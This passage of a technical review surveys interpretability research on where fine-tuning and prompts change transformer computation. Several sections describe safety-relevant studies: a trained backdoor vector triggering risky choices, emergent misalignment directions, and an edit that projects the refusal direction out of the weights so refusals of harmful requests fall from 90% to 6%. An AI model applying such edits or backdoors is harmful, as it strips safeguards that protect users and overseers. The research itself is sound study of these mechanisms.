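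Sun and colleagues also replayed each component's activation from the instruction-tuned model in the base model, using the same score to compare the two methods. On the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, replay ranked attention heads in the middle layers highest, along with nearby neurons. Weight Patching gave higher scores to neurons in the early layers, and the two lists overlapped little. One would expect this if many of the heads are relays.

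Further interventions supported this reading:

- Disabling a few of the top heads from the replay ranking badly damaged performance, but giving the base model the fine-tuned versions of those heads restored little of it.
- Disabling the early neurons from the Weight Patching ranking did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more of the behaviour.
- Among components after the anchor layer, restoring neurons recovered a large share of the behaviour and restoring heads recovered little.

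Sun and colleagues conclude that instruction following has a hierarchy in which early neurons produce the signal, middle-layer heads collect and route it, and later neurons turn it into output. They also traced which neurons feed the 20 highest-ranked heads. On average over six tasks in the 3B model, 35% of the neurons traced for a head were among those that Weight Patching had found independently, and the figure was 54% for the best-matching head. The hierarchy was similar across tasks, but the individual neurons largely differed.

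Part of the hierarchy follows from the method. A component above the anchor layer cannot change the state at the anchor, so the search could only find sources below it. Sun and colleagues instead scored the later components by how close they brought the base model's next-token probabilities to the tuned model's. The contrast between early neurons and middle-layer heads does not follow from the method in this way, so it is the more informative result.

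The result that sources are mostly neurons may partly reflect which weights the researchers chose to copy. For neurons, Weight Patching copies all the weights involved, but for heads it copies only the query and output weights, because several heads may share the same keys and values. If instruction tuning changed what a head reads mainly through its value weights, the method would underrate that head. Panigrahi and colleagues found many of their grafted weights in the value matrices, although in a different kind of model. Still, MLP weights did change more than attention weights on average, so a profile based on attention weights alone, like that of Zhao and colleagues, leaves out much of what instruction tuning does.

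The choice of tasks also matters. Sun and colleagues studied six kinds of instruction because the others in their benchmark did not produce a strong enough vector. Instructions that produce one clear direction in the middle of the network may be the most likely to have a tidy hierarchy.

Testing every neuron in Llama-2-13B separately took 1.77 million seconds of computation, or about 20 days. A first-order approximation, which multiplies each weight's change by the gradient of $F$ with respect to that weight, took 28 seconds. Its top 1,000 neurons matched 80% of the list from separate testing in the 3B model but only 49% in the 13B model, so in larger models it is useful for drawing up a shortlist but not a final ranking.

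### Training only some of the layers

A researcher can also train only certain layers and see what the model learns. This avoids the hybrid networks of grafting and stitching, because the trained layers adapt to the frozen ones. Unlike grafting, however, it shows where a behaviour could go rather than where ordinary fine-tuning put it.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used it to study whether models can report what they have learned. The researchers trained Qwen3 models to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with hidden weights for five attributes. For example, Gregor Samsa might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The training data contained only choices. In a separate conversation, the researchers then asked each model how heavily it had weighted each attribute. They defined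 faithfulness as the correlation between these reports and the preferences that the model's choices implied.

Qwen3-14B learned to choose well when LoRA trained all 40 of its layers, but its reports of its preferences were not faithful. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made the reports much more faithful, and the choices remained good (a correlation of at least 0.75 with the intended preferences). Atkinson and colleagues checked that the smaller number of trained weights did not explain the improvement. They hypothesize that the base model already has layers that put its preferences into words, and that these layers can use a new preference only if training adds it in earlier layers.

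Results from Qwen3-32B offer some support, since it became faithful without any restriction. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its faithfulness was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlation was 0.92 and faithfulness was 0.83. Atkinson and colleagues then removed the LoRA additions layer by layer. The 3,000-step version lost its trained behaviour 5 or 6 layers earlier than the 1,000-step version, which suggests that the preferences had moved to earlier layers during training. A faithful version of Gemma-4 31B showed the same early location.

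The researchers then trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each on one new character, on top of the two frozen versions of Qwen3-32B. In the faithful models, the adapter weights most important for choices and those most important for reports were both concentrated around layer 38 of 64. In the unfaithful models, the peak for choices was at layer 49. The researchers also ranked each adapter's weight matrices by their importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones, and tested the other task. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the effect. This is direct evidence that choices and reports used the same weights in the faithful models.

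This comparison is confounded because every faithful adapter was attached to the version with more training, while every unfaithful one was attached to the version with less. Differences between the two underlying models could therefore explain the contrast in layers even if faithfulness had no effect. The frozen-layer experiment is better evidence in this respect because the researchers chose which layers to freeze. However, it tested only one kind of preference in one model, and Atkinson and colleagues do not explain why unrestricted training moves preferences to lower layers.

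For some purposes, the middle layers are a better place to train than the early ones. Zhao and colleagues divided the OLMo2 models into five equal groups of layers and applied LoRA to only some of the groups. On GSM8K, the 7B model scored 37.5% with LoRA on a single group near the middle and 28% with LoRA on every layer. Training only the bottom group of the 13B model gave 22%, compared with 27% for all layers and 30% for the three middle groups. Training only the top group of the 1B model gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. The last layers were among the worst to train alone, even though they had changed most in ordinary fine-tuning.

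The advantage of the middle layers is less certain than their paper suggests. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so sampling error could account for a gap of three percentage points like the one in the 13B model. In Asiaee's matched-budget adapter test on the much smaller Pythia-410M, spreading LoRA over all layers gave the best result on GSM8K. The poor results from training only the last layers are easier to explain. Layers just below the output can change how the model expresses an answer, but few layers remain after them to work out a different one.

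### Does post-training move knowledge to later layers?

New facts depend on late MLP blocks in Gemma and Llama, which may suggest that fine-tuning shifts knowledge to higher layers. Researchers have tested this by running causal tracing, the method of Meng and colleagues, on a model before and after post-training and comparing the layers where restoring activations helps most. Their conclusions differ. Zhao and colleagues cite *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, by Du and colleagues (2025), for the view that fine-tuning leaves facts stored in the same places and mainly affects how confidently the model responds, but they think that new information settles in the middle layers and that changes in the top layers overwrite old features. Zhang, Xie and Zhang, in *L2-LoRA*, place the world knowledge from pre-training mainly in the lower layers.

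These positions conflict less if one separates old facts from new ones. A model could keep facts from pre-training where they were and use later layers for facts from fine-tuning. Tracing would then show no movement for old facts and a later peak for new ones. However, the preferences in Qwen3-32B moved to earlier layers as training continued, which suggests that even new information does not always end up in the same layers.

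Another limitation of causal tracing is that it restores activations, so a later peak after fine-tuning could mean either that the fact is now held in later weights or that the same weights still hold it but their output now passes through a later relay. Grafting can distinguish the two. Copying only the changed late-layer weights into the base model should reproduce part of the shift if the fact depends on them, and should have no effect if the late layers are only relaying.

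### Locating and editing

People often want to locate a behaviour so they can edit it, but Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit. This makes sense if many layers can carry the same information. An edit succeeds when it writes something that later layers can use, whether or not the original fact came from the edited layer. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a model stores a fact, as Nief and colleagues note.

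Locating the weights, and not just the activations, might help more. Sun and colleagues tried this by merging models specialised in instructions, mathematics and code. For each head and neuron, they gave more influence to the specialist whose weights had scored higher in Weight Patching. The merged models had the best average performance of the methods they compared. This result is useful in practice, but merging combines changes that training has already made, which is easier than deciding where to make a new one.

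The best layer for a new change seems to depend on the method used to make it. *Behemoth* (2026) reports that the layers identified by activation patching were the best ones to change for one editing method but not for fine-tuning. This may be because a direct edit has to insert a particular output at a particular point, so it helps to know where the network normally produces that output. Fine-tuning can reach the same output by adjusting many weights together, including weights that played no part in the original computation.

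## What a fine-tuned layer adds to the residual stream

Fine-tuning can change what a layer adds to the residual stream by changing the layer's weights or by changing its input. In the three-layer example, layer 3 adds 0.5 more after fine-tuning, although training did not change its weights. Researchers often describe fine-tuning as writing a behaviour into the residual stream at particular layers, but they have to separate these two effects before saying that a layer writes a trained behaviour.

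### Direct and inherited changes

Take any matrix that writes to the residual stream, such as the output matrix of an MLP block. In the base model it has weights $W_0$ and receives an input $x$. In the fine-tuned model it has weights $W_0 + \Delta W$ and receives $x'$. Its output changes by

$$(W_0 + \Delta W)x' - W_0x = (W_0x' - W_0x) + \Delta W x'$$

The bracketed term on the right is the inherited change, which the old weights produce because their input has changed. The last term, $\Delta W x'$, is the direct change, which the weight update adds.

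Suppose fine-tuning also changes layer 3 in the three-layer example, so that it adds 0.6 times its input instead of 0.5 times. Its input is 1 in the base model and 2 in the fine-tuned model.

| | Base write | Fine-tuned write | Inherited change | Direct change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |

The final state is 1.7 higher than in the base model, and 1.2 of that is direct. If ten more layers with unchanged weights follow, each adding half of what it receives, the difference grows to about 98, but the direct part is still 1.2. The old weights then account for almost 99% of the shift, yet undoing the updates to layers 2 and 3 would remove all of it. A large inherited share is therefore not evidence that the update was unimportant.

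The split also depends on which matrix it is applied to. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, analyse the kind of MLP block that most current models use. Its first matrices turn the input into a hidden vector $m$, and its output matrix $W_d$ turns $m$ into the write. For small changes in the weights,

$$\Delta\,\text{write} \approx (\Delta W_d)\,m + W_d\,\Delta m$$

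where $\Delta m$ comes from the updates to the first matrices. At the output matrix, the second term counts as inherited even when training changed other weights in the same block. Adila and colleagues use the expansion to compare fine-tuning with steering, which means adding a vector to the activations. A vector added before the block can imitate $W_d\,\Delta m$, but only one added after it can also supply $(\Delta W_d)\,m$.

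### How reinforcement learning shifts Qwen3 towards its thinking mode

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) applied the split to a behaviour the model already had. Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering or answer straight away. Both modes use the same weights, but in the non-thinking mode the prompt ends with an empty reasoning block. Zhu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on mathematics in this mode, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The 8B model's accuracy on 90 competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, and its answers became longer and more reflective. On fixed text, its middle-layer activations had moved 56% of the way along the direction that separates the two modes in the original model.

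To test whether this movement mattered, they swapped activations between the original and trained models during generation, but only within the "thinking subspace", the eight dimensions in each layer that separate the modes. Giving the trained model the original model's values removed 75% of the accuracy gain, and giving the original model the trained model's values transferred 50% of it. Swapping along eight high-variance directions instead removed 22% and transferred 25%, and random directions had even smaller effects. This suggests that the thinking subspace carries a large part of the accuracy gain from training.

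The shift along the thinking direction is zero in the first ten layers and appears at layers 12 to 14, but the split does not support the claim that training writes the thinking mode there. Across all the matrices that write to the residual stream, more than 99% of the shift was inherited. Zhu and colleagues then removed parts of the update and measured accuracy again. The last column gives the share of the gain that remained.

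| Update applied to the original 8B model | Accuracy | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 0% |
| Full update | 43.1% | 100% |
| Without the part that writes into the thinking subspace | 43.5% | 102% |
| Without an equally large part that writes into a random subspace | 44.7% | 107% |
| Without its eight largest singular directions | 31.5% | 52% |
| Only in matrices that do not write to the residual stream | 34.3% | 64% |
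| Only in matrices that write to the residual stream | 25.0% | 25% |

Training moved the model within the thinking subspace without needing to write into it. The update acts elsewhere, and the original output weights convert the result into a shift towards the thinking mode. This removal test is more informative than the 99% figure, which was just as high for the part of the shift unrelated to the thinking direction. Zhu and colleagues attribute that figure to the way any small update spreads through a large network.

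The test is itself limited, because the part of the update that Zhu and colleagues removed made up 0.6% of its squared size, no more than a random subspace of the same dimension would contain. Deleting so little would have been unlikely to destroy the gain. The result does rule out the possibility that training concentrated its writes on this subspace and the gain depended on them.

The sixth row of the table shows why the phrase "old weights" needs qualifying. Updates to the query, key and value matrices and to the first MLP matrices kept 64% of the gain on their own, although none of these matrices writes to the residual stream. They change the inputs to the output matrices, sometimes within the same layer, and the split counts all of these effects as inherited.

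Zhu and colleagues also found that much of the shift passes through certain attention heads. In the original 8B model, they took the 5% of heads that attend most to the empty reasoning block and blocked that attention, which moved the activations 78% of the way to the thinking mode. Copying only the output of one of these heads, in layer 18, from the trained model produced 44% of the trained shift. Training seems to have worked largely through heads that already kept the model in its non-thinking mode.

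### Adapters confined to one layer

Better evidence for writes at particular layers comes from experiments that allow training to write in only one place. The smallest possible update to a matrix is a LoRA adapter of rank one, $\Delta W = ba^\top$, whose direct change is

$$\Delta W x' = (a^\top x')\,b$$

The adapter adds a multiple of the same vector $b$ for every input, and only the size and sign of the multiple, $a^\top x'$, can vary. If the adapter is on an MLP block's output matrix, everything that training contributes enters the residual stream along the direction of $b$.

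A single rank-one adapter can be enough to produce emergent misalignment, as Turner and colleagues (2025) showed. Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B by training on risky financial advice (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026). Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted a direction from a rank-one fine-tune of the same model. According to Drake and Eberstadt (*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, 2026), Soligo's team then steered the original model with this direction and removed it from that fine-tune and two related ones.

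A related finding has held up less well. Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition during training, visible as a sudden turn in the adapter's vectors. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn only in the first phase of training, and across their runs it did not consistently coincide with misaligned behaviour.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, compared adapters on one layer with adapters on every layer of Gemma 3 12B. The single-layer adapters had rank 64 and were on the MLP output matrix only. In one task, the researchers trained the model on unlabelled examples of consistently risky or consistently safe choices, then tested whether it could describe its own attitude to risk. In another, the model saw inputs and outputs of a function under a code name and had to say what the function was.

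For risk, a single adapter on any layer from about 20 to 30 did as well as adapters on all layers, with the best result near layer 22. For the function $3x + 2$, single adapters worked in the early layers, and layer 2 was best. Adapters on all layers learned almost nothing that carried over to the function test, probably because they overfitted the training examples. *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (2026) reports a similar result for a robot-control model, where updating one layer of the part that produces actions performed comparably to full fine-tuning.

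As in Atkinson and colleagues' experiment with frozen layers, success at one layer shows that writing to the residual stream there is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that ordinary training would make the change there. Adapters on layers 20, 22 and 25 can each succeed separately, so success at one of them doesn't show that the behaviour belongs at that layer. In the function task, restricting training to one layer even changed what the model learned. To find out what ordinary fine-tuning does, one would have to take a model trained on all layers, remove the direct change at layer 22 and check whether the behaviour survives.

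### Fine-tunes that act like a constant vector

A rank-64 adapter can write in up to 64 independent directions, but Wang and colleagues found that theirs wrote almost entirely in one. They recorded what the best single-layer adapters added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The absolute cosine similarity was close to 1 for nearly every pair of tokens, which means the additions lay along almost the same line. This measure ignores sign and length, so the additions could still have differed in size or pointed in opposite directions along that line.

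Wang and colleagues then replaced the adapter with one fixed vector. A vector averaged from the adapter's additions reproduced part of the effect, though less reliably than the adapter. A vector trained from scratch did as well as the adapters or better, except on a backdoor task where every method generalised poorly. Although the vector was constant, the researchers chose where to apply it. They added it only at the last token before the answer in the risk task, and only at the code name in the function task.

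The evidence that constant vectors can replace a whole fine-tune is most extensive in image generation. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, studied six image models that reinforcement learning had improved at tasks such as drawing requested text. They froze each base model, added vectors to the output of every block, and trained these vectors to make the base model's predictions match the tuned model's. Although the vectors were the same for every prompt and every token of a given type, they recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the improvement.

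Averaging the activation differences between the tuned and base models worked much worse than fitting the vectors, recovering between 12% and 79%. For drawing text, the average recovered 21.5% and the fitted vectors 94.4%. The part of the fitted vectors at right angles to the average kept 96% of their gain, so the average mostly pointed in the wrong direction. So although Sharma and Trivedi's average difference hardly changed refusal in the stitching experiments, a different constant vector might have.

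A fitted constant is limited as evidence because it is trained for its effect on the output and may produce the right result through a mechanism that the fine-tuned model does not use. Meral and colleagues also spread their vectors over all the blocks, so their results do not show which layer matters.

Adding the average change that fine-tuning makes to the residual stream is sometimes enough to reproduce a behaviour in the base model. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) measures how often Llama-3.1-8B gives in to a misleading cue in the prompt. The researchers averaged the change that supervised fine-tuning made to the residual stream on prompts without a cue. Adding this average to the base model at layer 12 raised this rate from 0.18 to 0.87, while a random vector of about the same size left it at 0.18. The average includes what all earlier layers wrote to the stream, so it does not show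 which layer produced the behaviour.

Adding a constant vector to the residual stream can produce behaviour that depends on the prompt, because the frozen layers combine the vector with whatever else is in the stream. Wang and colleagues trained a vector as a backdoor, to make a model choose risky options only when a trigger was present. On new examples like those in training, the model made risky choices only when the prompt contained the trigger, even though they added the vector every time. When they restored the base model's attention queries at the last token in every layer, the trigger stopped working. The vector had apparently changed what the last token attended to, so that it picked up the trigger when there was one.

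Meral and colleagues found something similar in an image model. Most of the gain disappeared when the image tokens attended to the base model's keys and values for the prompt instead of the steered ones. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), however, a vector trained by reinforcement learning and added just before the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked almost entirely through that layer's MLP block and the output step rather than attention.

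### Traces in unrelated text

If a fine-tune adds roughly the same vector everywhere, the vector should be present even in text unrelated to the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that it is. The researchers ran base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They converted the average difference into words by inserting it into a prompt that makes a model name what a vector represents. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as the model answered unrelated questions. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist with the difference added, the model promoted high-growth stocks and talked of doubling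 returns.

The study covers 33 fine-tunes of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned harmful advice, six had learned a game in which they hide a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. An AI agent that saw these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. Agents without the results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

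The trace also affected the models' predictions. When the researchers replaced the component of the fine-tuned activations along the average difference with the base model's values, predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse, while in the Qwen and Llama models they tested, predictions on ordinary text got better. Overfitting would produce this pattern, because a model trained only on examples about baking cakes can reduce its loss by representing "cake baking" all the time.

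Adding unrelated text to the training data removed most of the trace. Mixing 4,000 samples of ordinary text into 40,000 fine-tuning samples reduced it substantially, and mixing in 40,000 left the agents unable to identify the topic reliably. The models also learned the false facts less well when this text was added, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, left little or no trace.

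The evidence that fine-tuning adds a constant vector is therefore strongest for narrow fine-tunes, partly because their training data were narrow. Many experiments on where fine-tuned behaviours are located use such models, including those trained on bad medical advice. Their results may make trained behaviour look simpler and more uniform than it is after broad training. The traces also do not show which layer they come from, because the researchers measured the state accumulated by the middle of the network.

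### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data

Drake and Eberstadt asked whether the training method affects what fine-tuning adds to the residual stream. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained unmarked security flaws, using either rank-32 LoRA on all linear layers or full fine-tuning. They then found a direction in layers 49 to 53 of a LoRA model that had become broadly misaligned by taking the average difference between its activations on misaligned and aligned answers.

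They then measured how strongly each update writes along that direction. For an update $\Delta W$ to a matrix that writes to the residual stream, and a unit vector $p$ along the direction, the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert p^\top \Delta W \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2 / d}$$

where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. A random direction would score 1 on average. The table shows the instruction-tuned model, averaged over four training runs.

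| Method | Misaligned answers, flawed code | Write along the direction, flawed code | Write along the direction, secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 3.41% | 3.68 | 1.71 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.34% | 1.43 | 1.45 |

LoRA fine-tuning on flawed code concentrated its direct writes on the direction, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. For Qwen3's thinking mode, a LoRA update wrote no more into the relevant subspace than expected by chance. Direct writes can therefore be part of how training changes behaviour, but they are not always necessary.

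The learning rate may explain part of Sharma and Trivedi's contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning, but it does not seem to explain this one. LoRA still produced misalignment when Drake and Eberstadt trained it at the full fine-tuning rate, and full fine-tuning produced almost none at several rates. The measure itself is less reliable, because when they built a second direction without using any misaligned fine-tune, none of the updates was concentrated on it (1.04 to 1.49). The original direction may partly describe one kind of LoRA fine-tune instead of misalignment in general.

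Full fine-tuning also produces misalignment. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, 22% of the model's answers were misaligned, close to the 25% with LoRA. Removing this model's own misalignment direction roughly halved the rate, from about 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction left it near 22%. When Drake and Eberstadt rebuilt the medical update from its largest components, misalignment returned gradually as they added more components, which suggests that the update spreads the behaviour over many directions.

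They also took directions from one model and added them to another that shared only its pre-training. Adding the direction from a model fine-tuned on flawed code made 2.8% of the receiving model's answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. The effect was small but real, and it depended on the receiving model. In the ordinary instruction-tuned model, the same direction produced no misaligned answers out of 800, while the second direction made 11.5% misaligned at the same strength.

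Pushing activations along a direction during training had less predictable results. Pushing them towards misalignment during full fine-tuning on flawed code produced no more misalignment than a random push. Pushing them away from misalignment during medical fine-tuning raised the misalignment rate from 19% to 28%, in all three training runs. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the optimiser compensated by moving further in the direction that the intervention opposed.

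### Edits that stay while the behaviour returns

Researchers can also write an intervention into the weights themselves and then see whether later training undoes it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, did this with refusal of harmful requests. They found a direction $d$ of length 1 that separates harmful from harmless prompts and removed it from the matrices that write to the residual stream:

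$$W' = W - dd^\top W$$

After this edit, $d^\top W' = 0$, so the matrices cannot write anything along $d$. Glass and colleagues edited three Llama models this way and used a partial version, whose strength varied by layer, for Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B. On average, the edit reduced the refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned all the weights on an ordinary instruction dataset in which about 0.1% of the answers were refusals, and the refusal rate rose to 61%. The same training hardly changed the refusal rate of unedited models, so the rise was a recovery from the edit.

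In these runs, training left the edit almost intact. The matrices regained on average only 1% of their original strength along $d$, and always less than 2%, so someone who inspected only the weights would have concluded that refusal was still disabled. Across all 20 runs, which included a second kind of fine-tuning and a second edit that made answers shorter, the extent to which the behaviour returned did not correlate significantly with the extent to which training had undone the edit ($r = 0.23$, $p = 0.32$).

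The split between direct and inherited changes narrows down what could have happened in the Llama models. If $U$ is the later update, what a matrix writes along $d$ is

$$d^\top(W' + U)x' = d^\top U x'$$

The edited weights contribute nothing along $d$, whatever input they receive. The recovered refusals must therefore depend either on small new writes along $d$, which later layers might amplify, or on other directions. Glass and colleagues think the models now refuse through a different mechanism, but they did not test this. One test would be to remove $d$ from the activations again after fine-tuning. If the models still refused, refusal would no longer depend on $d$.

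## Where prompts and examples take effect

A prompted effect leaves no changed weights to copy, remove or compare, so researchers have to look for it in the activations. Suppose the system prompt is "You are a doctor" and the user asks about a headache. The instruction reaches the answer in three steps:

1. Encoding: the layers process the instruction's tokens and build up a representation of their meaning at those positions.
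2. Transport: attention heads at later positions read the keys and values of those tokens and add what they find to the residual stream.
3. Output: at the position where the next word is due, later layers turn this information into a prediction.

In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain found that when they gave models a persona, early MLP blocks turned the persona's tokens into richer representations, which attention heads in the middle layers then used to shape the output. But attention can carry the instruction forward at every layer, so the two steps do not occupy separate blocks of layers.

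Each of the usual interventions tests only part of this route.

| Intervention | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Patch the state at the last token of the instruction | Whether that position holds a usable encoding of the instruction |
| Replace the prompt's keys and values in some layers | Whether later tokens still need to attend to the prompt in those layers |
| Patch or add a vector at the last token of the whole prompt | Whether the information has arrived there and later layers can use it |
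| Add such a vector and disable some later heads | Whether those heads turn the information into output |

### Task vectors and function vectors

The first compact accounts of prompted behaviour dealt with few-shot prompts. A prompt like "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:" does not state a task, so the model has to infer from the examples that it should give opposites. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) proposed that a single vector can replace the examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2024) built such a vector from the outputs of selected attention heads. *Steering off Course* (Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) later tested both methods and described them in a common notation.

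A task vector is the residual stream at the last token of a few-shot prompt, after some layer $\ell$. To get a function vector, a researcher averages each attention head's output over many ten-example prompts for the same task and adds up the averages for a chosen set $A_n$ of $n$ heads:

$$v_{\text{function}} = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in A_n} \bar a_{\ell j}$$

where $\bar a_{\ell j}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$. The researcher chooses the heads by patching. The model sees examples with randomly paired answers, which say nothing about the task, and the researcher inserts one head's average output from the real examples. The heads that do most to restore the right answer go into the sum.

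To test either vector, the researcher gives the model a new query with no examples and changes the state at one layer:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow \alpha h_\ell + \lambda v$$

For a task vector, $\alpha$ is 0 and $\lambda$ is 1, so the vector replaces the state. For a function vector, both are normally 1, so the vector is added to the state. The score is the model's accuracy with the vector divided by its accuracy with five examples. If a model gives the right opposite of a word 80% of the time with five examples and 60% with the vector, it scores 75%. This score is a little higher than the recovery fraction, which would first subtract the model's accuracy with neither.

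Because the query is new, the vector must carry information about the task that later layers can apply to a different word, rather than just the answer. A task vector is a whole residual state, so it shows only that this information has arrived by layer $\ell$. A function vector contains the outputs of particular heads, so it is better evidence of which components brought the information there. Neither method tests how the network first encoded the examples.

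### How often the vectors work

The original studies covered only a handful of models. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues tested the two methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Their 11 tasks included giving antonyms, past tenses and capital cities, and translating words into and out of English. They tried inserting the vector at every layer. For function vectors, they also searched over the number of heads and the strength $\lambda$. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of five-example accuracy.

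| Method | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

If anything, these figures overstate performance, because Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues kept the best-scoring settings for each combination. Even with those settings, function vectors failed to reach half of the five-example accuracy in a quarter of the combinations. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. Post-trained models did better than their base versions with function vectors but worse with task vectors.

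The tests also suggest that some few-shot tasks depend on more than a few heads. In Mistral-7B, the function vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the heads in the model. Translating from English required more heads than translating into English.

Even when a vector failed, the models were using the examples, since the score is relative to their accuracy with examples in the prompt. Information from the examples must have reached the answer in a form that one fixed vector at one layer did not capture. For instance, it might have depended on the query or passed through several layers or positions.

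Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, offer a theory of when a compact representation should be enough. They model a task as a vector of coefficients $w$ in a linear regression and suppose that the tasks in a family differ along only $r$ directions, so that

$$w = U\beta$$

where $U$ holds the shared directions and $\beta$ contains $r$ numbers. A learner that exploits this structure has only $r$ numbers to estimate from the examples, however many dimensions the input has. If transformers do something similar, the information about the task should be concentrated in a small part of the residual stream.

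Tang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B prompts whose examples all illustrated one factual relation. Corrupting the prompts so that the examples no longer agreed lowered accuracy. They then restored part of the model's hidden state from the clean prompt. Restoring a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while restoring all the other dimensions recovered none of it. Inserting the subspace values for a different relation moved the model's answers towards that relation. Random subspaces of the same size had little effect.

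The most informative of these results is that patching the other 4,000 or so dimensions failed, because it shows that not just any large enough patch would have worked. But the theory applies to families of tasks with a shared structure, and Tang and colleagues chose such a family. The result also does not establish that the computation that infers the relation is equally compact.

### Patching from ten examples into one

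Later layers can use a summary of the examples in a prompt, as shown by replacing the examples with a vector. This does not show what additional examples change inside the network. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) studied this by patching activations from a prompt with ten examples into prompts with one example or none.

Each example consists of three arbitrary tokens that follow a rule, such as ABA ("lamp river lamp") or ABB ("lamp river river"). The query gives two new tokens, and the model has to supply the third. Yang and colleagues (2025) had earlier traced this task to three groups of attention heads. Abstraction heads identify which role each token plays, induction heads continue the pattern of roles at the query, and retrieval heads fetch the token that fills the role. In Gemma 2-2B, which has 26 layers, the leading abstraction heads are in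 layers 6 and 8, the leading induction head in layer 14, and the leading retrieval head in layer 18.

Gemma follows the ABA rule 17% of the time with one example and 99% of the time with ten. The table shows the results of Wessel's patching in the outputs of these heads from the ten-example run.

| Heads patched (ABA rule) | Accuracy with one example | Accuracy with no examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 1% |
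| Retrieval heads only | 67% | 18% |
| All available groups | 88% | 56% |

The rise from 17% to 88% is a recovery fraction of 0.87. On the ABB rule, the same patch raised accuracy from 57% to 93%. In the test with no examples, Wessel could patch only the induction and retrieval heads, because abstraction heads write to the third token of each example. The patched heads were 16 of the model's 208. Patching randomly chosen heads instead left accuracy below 1%.

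Part of the rise may come from inserting the answer itself. The two prompts shared their tokens, so the retrieval heads' recorded outputs may already have contained the right answer, and patching these heads alone raised accuracy to 67%. Wessel argues that inserting the answer would have raised accuracy to 99%, but an incomplete copy of the answer could also fall short of that. Better evidence comes from a test in which the ten examples used entirely different tokens. Patching the induction heads still raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 60% to 83%, exactly as high as with matching tokens. Unrelated tokens gave 69% of the effect of matching ones in Gemma and 52% in Qwen3-4B. The induction heads therefore carry some information about the rule itself, along with information about particular tokens in Gemma and Qwen3-4B.

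Wessel also built a function vector for each rule from 29 heads and added it at layer 12 to prompts without examples. This raised accuracy on the ABA rule from 1% to 86%, while accuracy with a random vector of the same size was 0.5%. With the function vector added, disabling the retrieval heads reduced accuracy to 13%. Disabling the induction heads reduced it only to 65%, and made no difference on the ABB rule. The vector can therefore replace much of what the induction heads contribute, but the retrieval heads are still needed to turn the rule into a token. Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25 to get this result, so it shows what the later heads can respond to, but not how strongly ten examples normally affect them.

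Adding examples mostly strengthened heads that were already active. Going from one example to ten raised the measured effect of Gemma's leading induction head on the ABB rule from 0.9 to 7.4, while the most important induction and retrieval heads stayed largely the same. Wessel concludes that the circuit exists in the weights before any examples appear in the prompt, and that examples give it a stronger input. The evidence is good for these rules, which involve little more than copying the right token, but harder tasks might require computation that is not ready in advance.

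### From translation to nonlinear maps

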